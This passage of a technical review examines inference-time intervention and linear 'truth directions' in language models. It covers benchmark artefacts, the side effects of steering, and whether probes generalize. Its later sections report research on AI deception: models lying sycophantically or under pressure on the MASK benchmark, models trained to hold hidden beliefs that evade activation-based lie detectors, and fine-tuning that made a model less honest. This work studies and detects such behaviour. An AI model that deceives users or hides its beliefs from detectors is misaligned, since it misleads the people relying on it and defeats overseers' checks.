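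Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is not purely an artefact. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and "no" is often the right response to one. They also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the six features perform barely better than chance.

Turner's tricks hardly matter for ITI's own multiple-choice scores. Li and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options and pick the odd one out. Negation could still have helped, since making every answer that begins with "No" more probable would favour the correct ones, but the gains were small. In the comparison with few-shot prompting, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 25.9%, while true\*informative rose by 13 points. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca and from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna. ITI seems to change what a model writes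 much more than how it ranks the reference answers.

ITI is known for its open-ended scores, for which the model writes its own answers instead of choosing from options. Steering might raise these scores just by making the model deny things more often, which is much narrower than making it truthful. A denial is often true on TruthfulQA, so the judge would be right to give it credit. Li and colleagues found improvements across most of the benchmark's categories, with no single category responsible for the total. This is evidence against a trick tied to a particular topic, but not against a general change in how the model answers.

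The surface cues are most troubling for the directions, because a mean difference contains everything that differs on average between true and false answers, including style. In the binary version, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. If a model represents an opening negation by adding some vector $n$ to its activations, the mean difference contains $(0.25 - 0.06)\,n = 0.19\,n$, even if $n$ has nothing to do with truth. The proportions will be different in the 5,918 answers that ITI used, but there is no reason to expect true and false answers there to open with a negation equally often.

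Namjoo and colleagues tested how much linear classifiers rely on the style of TruthfulQA answers. They trained a classifier on each of nine models' frozen representations of the answers, then tested it on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below chance. Training it on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA raised this to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, the nine classifiers got between 53% and 68% right, and cleaning made no significant difference. The classifiers used a representation of the whole text rather than single attention heads, and most of the models were small, so the result does not transfer directly to ITI. But it makes it likely that ITI's probes and directions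 partly capture the style of true answers on TruthfulQA.

### What the shift costs

A steered model can become more truthful by saying less. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions, so it is among the examples ITI learns its directions from. Li and colleagues tracked the trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness by counting how often the model gave this reply as they varied α.

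The main tables in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI) leave out informativeness, but dividing the true\*informative score by the percentage of truthful answers gives it. Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93% (51.5/55.6) before ITI to about 84% (74.0/88.6) after.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Informative, by division (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 96.5 → 88.6 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
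| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99.4 → 97.7 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 92.6 → 83.5 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much of the added truthfulness came from uninformative answers. If every false answer is informative, as Lin and colleagues found for GPT-3, then every uninformative answer is truthful. The share of uninformative answers rose by about 9 points on Vicuna, where truthfulness rose by 33 points, and by less than 2 on Alpaca, where truthfulness rose by 34. On LLaMA-7B it rose by about 8 points and truthfulness by 17.5, so nearly half of the improvement may have come from answers that told the user nothing useful. The true increases in uninformative answers could be a little smaller, because GPT-judge underestimated informativeness. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative still rose on all three models, by roughly 10 points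 on LLaMA-7B, 32 on Alpaca and 24 on Vicuna.

Cross-entropy measures how much the intervention worsens ordinary text prediction. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, here in a sample of web pages. Assuming natural logarithms, Vicuna's increase of 0.73 means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about half ($e^{-0.73} \approx 0.48$). For LLaMA-7B, it fell by about a quarter.

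Li and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the shift, which is zero if the predictions are identical. It was 0.40 for LLaMA-7B, 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Supervised fine-tuning had a divergence of only 0.01, but the comparison favors it because Li and colleagues alternated fine-tuning with further training on web text to keep the divergence low.

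All of these side effects depend on α, the strength of the intervention. As α increases, true\*informative first rises and then falls, because the model eventually loses more in informativeness than it gains in truthfulness. Li and colleagues had no theory of the best value and recommended finding it by trial and error. One of their side experiments shows that looking only at truthfulness can be misleading. When they steered individual activation values with large probe weights instead of whole heads, 55.3% of answers were truthful, compared with 45.1% for the usual method, but informativeness was only about 71% and cross-entropy rose to 4.01.

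### Newer evidence on side effects

Checks on fluency and informativeness can miss other kinds of damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five steering methods, including the mean difference, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods mostly preserved general abilities. They also mostly preserved behaviours closely related to the one being steered when the test resembled the training data, but those behaviours got substantially worse under changed or adversarial conditions. The paper's survey of earlier work lists ITI among the methods evaluated only for the coherence of their output.

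The loss of informativeness, at least, is not inevitable. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adapted a standard tool from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. Their method, A-LQR, approximates each layer by a linear function and works out in advance how a push at one layer will affect the later ones. At layer $k$ it adds

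$$u_k = \left(\beta_k^{*} - v_k^{\top} z_k\right) K_k v_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the current activation, $v_k$ is the mean-difference direction scaled to length 1, $\beta_k^{*}$ is the target value along that direction, and $K_k$ is a matrix computed beforehand to reach the target with as little intervention as possible. The bracket measures how far the activation still is from the target. An activation that is already there gets no push at all, whereas ITI would push it just as hard as any other.

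Skifstad and colleagues reran ITI as a baseline, using the Allen Institute's judges. The figures are percentages for the unsteered model, ITI and A-LQR, in that order.

| Model | True\*informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 / 47.5 / 67.8 | 96.1 / 94.7 / 92.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 / 53.2 / 63.6 | 97.4 / 90.1 / 96.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 / 57.0 / 76.3 | 96.4 / 96.5 / 94.4 |
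| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 / 53.2 / 84.7 | 97.0 / 95.2 / 97.6 |

A-LQR kept informativeness above 96% on two of the four models while raising true\*informative by 17 and 29 points. On the two Qwen models, though, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 71.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 82.8% to 75.4% for the larger one. ITI left MMLU accuracy intact on all four models but improved truthfulness much less, and on two of them it slightly lowered the main score.

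### Does steering beat prompting?

A user who can get the same effect by writing a better prompt has little reason to accept the loss in helpfulness. Few-shot prompting beat ITI on LLaMA-7B in the original paper, and prompting has also done better in most later comparisons.

Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, more factual through steering. Their method, BiDPO, trains a vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely relative to incorrect ones, and subtracting it does the opposite. Training on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised the multiple-choice accuracy of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 points, compared with 4 points from putting the same questions in the prompt.

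The result reversed on an updated Gemini 1.5. BiDPO still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with the 256 examples now reached 95%. The vectors also made answers to open-ended questions slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. They ended the project. Steering had apparently looked better than it was because the first version of Gemini 1.5 they tested was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. During this work, the team also came to distrust multiple-choice TruthfulQA, so they were unsure how well either set of scores measured factuality.

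In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale, though not for truthfulness. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in responses to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, and steering with the mean difference averaged 0.239.

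Their results also match Li and colleagues' findings about directions. Probe weights and the mean difference detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942, but the probe's steering score was only 0.098. They also saw ITI's trade-off, as stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well with every method.

The low scores partly reflect how researchers choose or train the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. With better-chosen features, the autoencoders came close to the performance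 of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that had itself scored 0.615 on *AxBench*, well short of prompting.

Steering did have an advantage over written instructions in keeping a concept out of the responses. The vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction. A user can write prompts that contradict an instruction, but can't directly change a vector that the developer adds to the activations.

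## Whether truth directions generalize

Researchers who say that a model has a "truth direction" may mean that the direction separates true from false statements in one dataset, that it also does so in datasets not used to find it, or that adding it to the activations makes the model more truthful on many kinds of task. ITI's probe accuracy of 83.3% is evidence only for separation within one dataset. The broader claims need separate tests, and a direction that transfers well as a classifier may still be useless for steering.

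### The case for a general direction

Li and colleagues tested whether steering transfers by running ITI on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU with the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, and TriviaQA consists of questions from trivia enthusiasts. For these two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and LLaMA-7B scored a point if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one.

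| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | LLaMA-7B (%) | With ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50 | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU | 25 | 35.7 | 40.2 |

Measured by multiple-choice score, ITI helped about as much on the three other benchmarks as on TruthfulQA, which supplied its directions and where the gain was only about 3 points. On Natural Questions, though, it only took the model from slightly below chance to slightly above. Li and colleagues concluded that ITI may at least partially transfer. ITI's largest gains on TruthfulQA came when the model wrote its own answers, which none of the three other tests had it do.

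Zou and colleagues went further and argued that models have a consistent internal concept of truth. Their evidence concerns classification and tests transfer in the opposite direction, from other data to TruthfulQA. They prompted LLaMA-2-Chat models to consider how truthful each answer was, then scored the answer by how far the resulting activation pointed along a reading vector. They computed this vector from three sources: 50 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, five question-answer pairs generated by the 13-billion-parameter model, and the six sample questions in TruthfulQA's standard prompt. The table gives MC1 accuracy in percent. "Verbal rating" means the model described each answer's truthfulness in words.

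| Model size | Standard scoring | Verbal rating | Reading vector, worst to best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The three sources gave similar results, and science questions are unlikely to teach a classifier that TruthfulQA's correct answers often deny what the question assumes. This is fairly good evidence that a truth direction can transfer as a classifier. In the largest model, however, a verbal rating already recovered most of the improvement, so much of the information could be obtained by asking the model. Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. "Dishonesty" is a strong word here, because the standard score only measures which answer is the most likely text.

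*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used much simpler statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Other probes, trained to tell likely from unlikely text, did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

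They then tested whether such directions affect what the model does. They showed it statements about Spanish words, shifted its activations, and recorded whether it labelled each statement TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}},$$

where $PD$ is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. $PD^{+}$ is its average over true statements, $PD^{-}$ its average over false ones, and $PD^{-}_{*}$ its average over false ones after the shift. A value of 0 means that the shift did nothing. A value of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

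On the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, compared with 0.33 for the logistic regression direction from the same data. The effect therefore carried over from geography to vocabulary. But the shift changed the model's verdict on a given sentence, so the result does not show that it would make the model write true answers. The mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although it is a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because true translations are also the probable ones.

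In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible account of why training would produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Knowing whether the text so far is true therefore helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. A direction that arises this way may reflect the source of a text as much as the truth of any one statement in it.

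### The persona explanation

The forum reader who thought that ITI mostly changes style attributed this to a change of persona. A language model can imitate many kinds of writer, and ITI may push it to imitate a careful one. TruthfulQA's true answers sound like a careful writer and its false answers don't, so the difference between their mean activations would capture the persona even if the model had no general truth direction. The reader granted that a model can imitate a careful writer better if it knows which facts are true.

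Telling the two explanations apart requires questions whose cautious answer is false. For example, if a model is asked whether any frog can survive being frozen, the true answer sounds bold ("Yes, wood frogs freeze in winter and thaw out alive") and the false one sounds careful ("No, there is no good evidence that any frog survives freezing"). Steering along a general truth direction should make the true answer more likely, while steering towards a careful persona should favour the false one. Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers in this way, using pairs with swapped styles, and one classifier did much worse than chance. Running such pairs through a steered model would test ITI itself.

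ITI's results on other benchmarks don't settle whether its truth directions generalize. Short factual answers leave little room for hedging, which is evidence against the improvement being only a change of style. However, GPT-4 wrote the false answers to sound as plausible as possible, so a model that had only become less likely to give plausible-sounding answers would also have improved.

### Negated sentences

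The best-known failure of truth probes is on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier methods, a small neural network that reads activations and Contrast-Consistent Search. Both failed to generalize in very basic ways on LLaMA 30b (*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their summary of the work). Classifiers trained on affirmative statements did badly on negated ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

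A small example shows how the failure can arise. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true. Suppose the model's activations encode two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The first, $t$, is whether the sentence is true. The second, $a$, is whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe could mistake $a$ for truth. Here $t$ is +1 for both sentences, but $a$ is +1 for the sentence about France and −1 for the one about Australia.

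In affirmative sentences $a$ always equals $t$, so a probe that has seen no others cannot tell them apart and may give weight to both. If the weights are $g$ and $h$, its score is

$$s = g\,t + h\,a = \begin{cases} (g+h)\,t & \text{for affirmative sentences} \\ (g-h)\,t & \text{for negated sentences.} \end{cases}$$

If $g$ is larger than $h$, the probe also works on negated sentences. If they are equal, it does no better than chance. If $h$ is larger, it ranks every false negated sentence above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. The model may therefore have a perfectly general truth feature even though the probe fails. Adding negated sentences to the training data should help because $a$ then no longer predicts the label, and Marks and Tegmark found that it did help.

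In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed the negation problem by identifying two directions in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses its sign when they do. A classifier based on these directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Which direction dominates depends on the layer. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences about cities. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, the same reversal as in the example. In the middle layers, the probes got both right. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related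 variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction was ahead. The two-dimensional picture seems to describe a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. The result also matters for ITI, which picks heads by their accuracy within one dataset, because a probe can be almost perfect by that measure and still fail completely on slightly different sentences.

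Generalization also depends on the model's capability. In June 2025, Bao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also probed the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues describe, so probes at a later layer might have done better.

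### One training dataset or many

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether ITI's truth directions work as classifiers on other datasets, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Like Li and colleagues, they trained probes on attention-head outputs using only TruthfulQA. On Llama-2-7B-Chat activations, logistic regression classified held-out TruthfulQA answers with 82.3% accuracy and the mean difference with 77.1%. On eight other datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two methods averaged 54.4% and 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63.3%.

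The mean difference from TruthfulQA barely distinguished true answers from false ones on other datasets, which makes it harder to explain ITI's gains on other benchmarks by a general truth direction. However, the models and the details of the probes differ, and part of the drop in accuracy may come from the fixed cut-off score above which Liu and colleagues labelled an answer true. If all of a dataset's activations lay on one side of the cut-off, accuracy would be 50% even if the direction ranked the answers perfectly.

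Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which came from other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the mean difference, and to 77.1% for the mean difference on Mistral-7B. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples in each. These results suggest that there is a truth direction that generalizes to some extent, and that using TruthfulQA alone is a poor way to find it. They left steering with this direction to future work.

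### Different tasks

Azizian and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in June 2025, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Bao and colleagues. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and found that most failed on the other datasets, except between similar tasks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Probes trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

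Much of the disagreement comes from what the probes had to detect. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on simple statements that people had labelled true or false. Azizian and colleagues had the model answer questions and trained probes to predict whether its answers were correct. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake may have no internal sign that the result is false, so the probe has to rely on something like uncertainty, which may look different in arithmetic and in recall. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the statement probes from Bao and colleagues also gave a modest improvement when applied to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to TriviaQA questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those that the probe accepted.

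Poulis and colleagues show that how well a probe generalizes depends on the difficulty of the task, even when the subject stays the same. A probe trained on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" classified such sentences almost perfectly. On lists of five cities, its AUROC fell to 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Truth also became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and arithmetic probes transferred better to facts.

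In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that general and task-specific truth directions exist side by side. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well between those domains. They did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. This shows that one direction can fit every kind of truth in the training data, but not that it would work on a new kind.

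Their analysis also weakens the argument from perpendicular directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all 8,192 dimensions of the model's activations alike, but the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can agree on those and differ randomly on the rest. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

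This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed are real, but low cosine similarity makes the directions look more different than they are.

Probes still struggle with deliberate lies. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a 2026 comparison of lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors that read activations worked better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. According to Anthropic, one hypothesis for such failures is that detectors learn the wrong features from lies that the model did not produce itself.

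### Does steering transfer?

Few of these studies steered a model, so the claim that matters most for ITI has the least evidence. Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, so a cautious style could not help. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of their probabilities by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the relative log-probability by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

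Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. If so, the general direction could help detect falsehoods but not prevent them. However, the effects are small, and the directions come from probe weights, which tend to steer worse than mean differences. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

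Steering for honesty has transferred better. In 2026, researchers computed a single direction from Llama-3.3-70B's responses to 50 scenarios under honest and malicious instructions, then used it to steer the model in quite different settings. On MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure models to lie, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on how they applied the direction. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on risky financial advice had made it less honest, and the same direction raised that copy's score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%.

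Adding the vector at every token, as ITI does, badly damaged ordinary answers, which beat the unsteered model's in only about 9% of comparisons. A gentler version, which mainly shifted activations that were far on the dishonest side, won about 42%, close to the 50% that would mean no loss of quality. These results are good evidence that one direction can make a model more honest across tasks. But if a direction is computed from honest and malicious instructions, the persona explanation accounts for it at least as well as a general representation of truth does. Such a direction also cannot correct a model that has its facts wrong.
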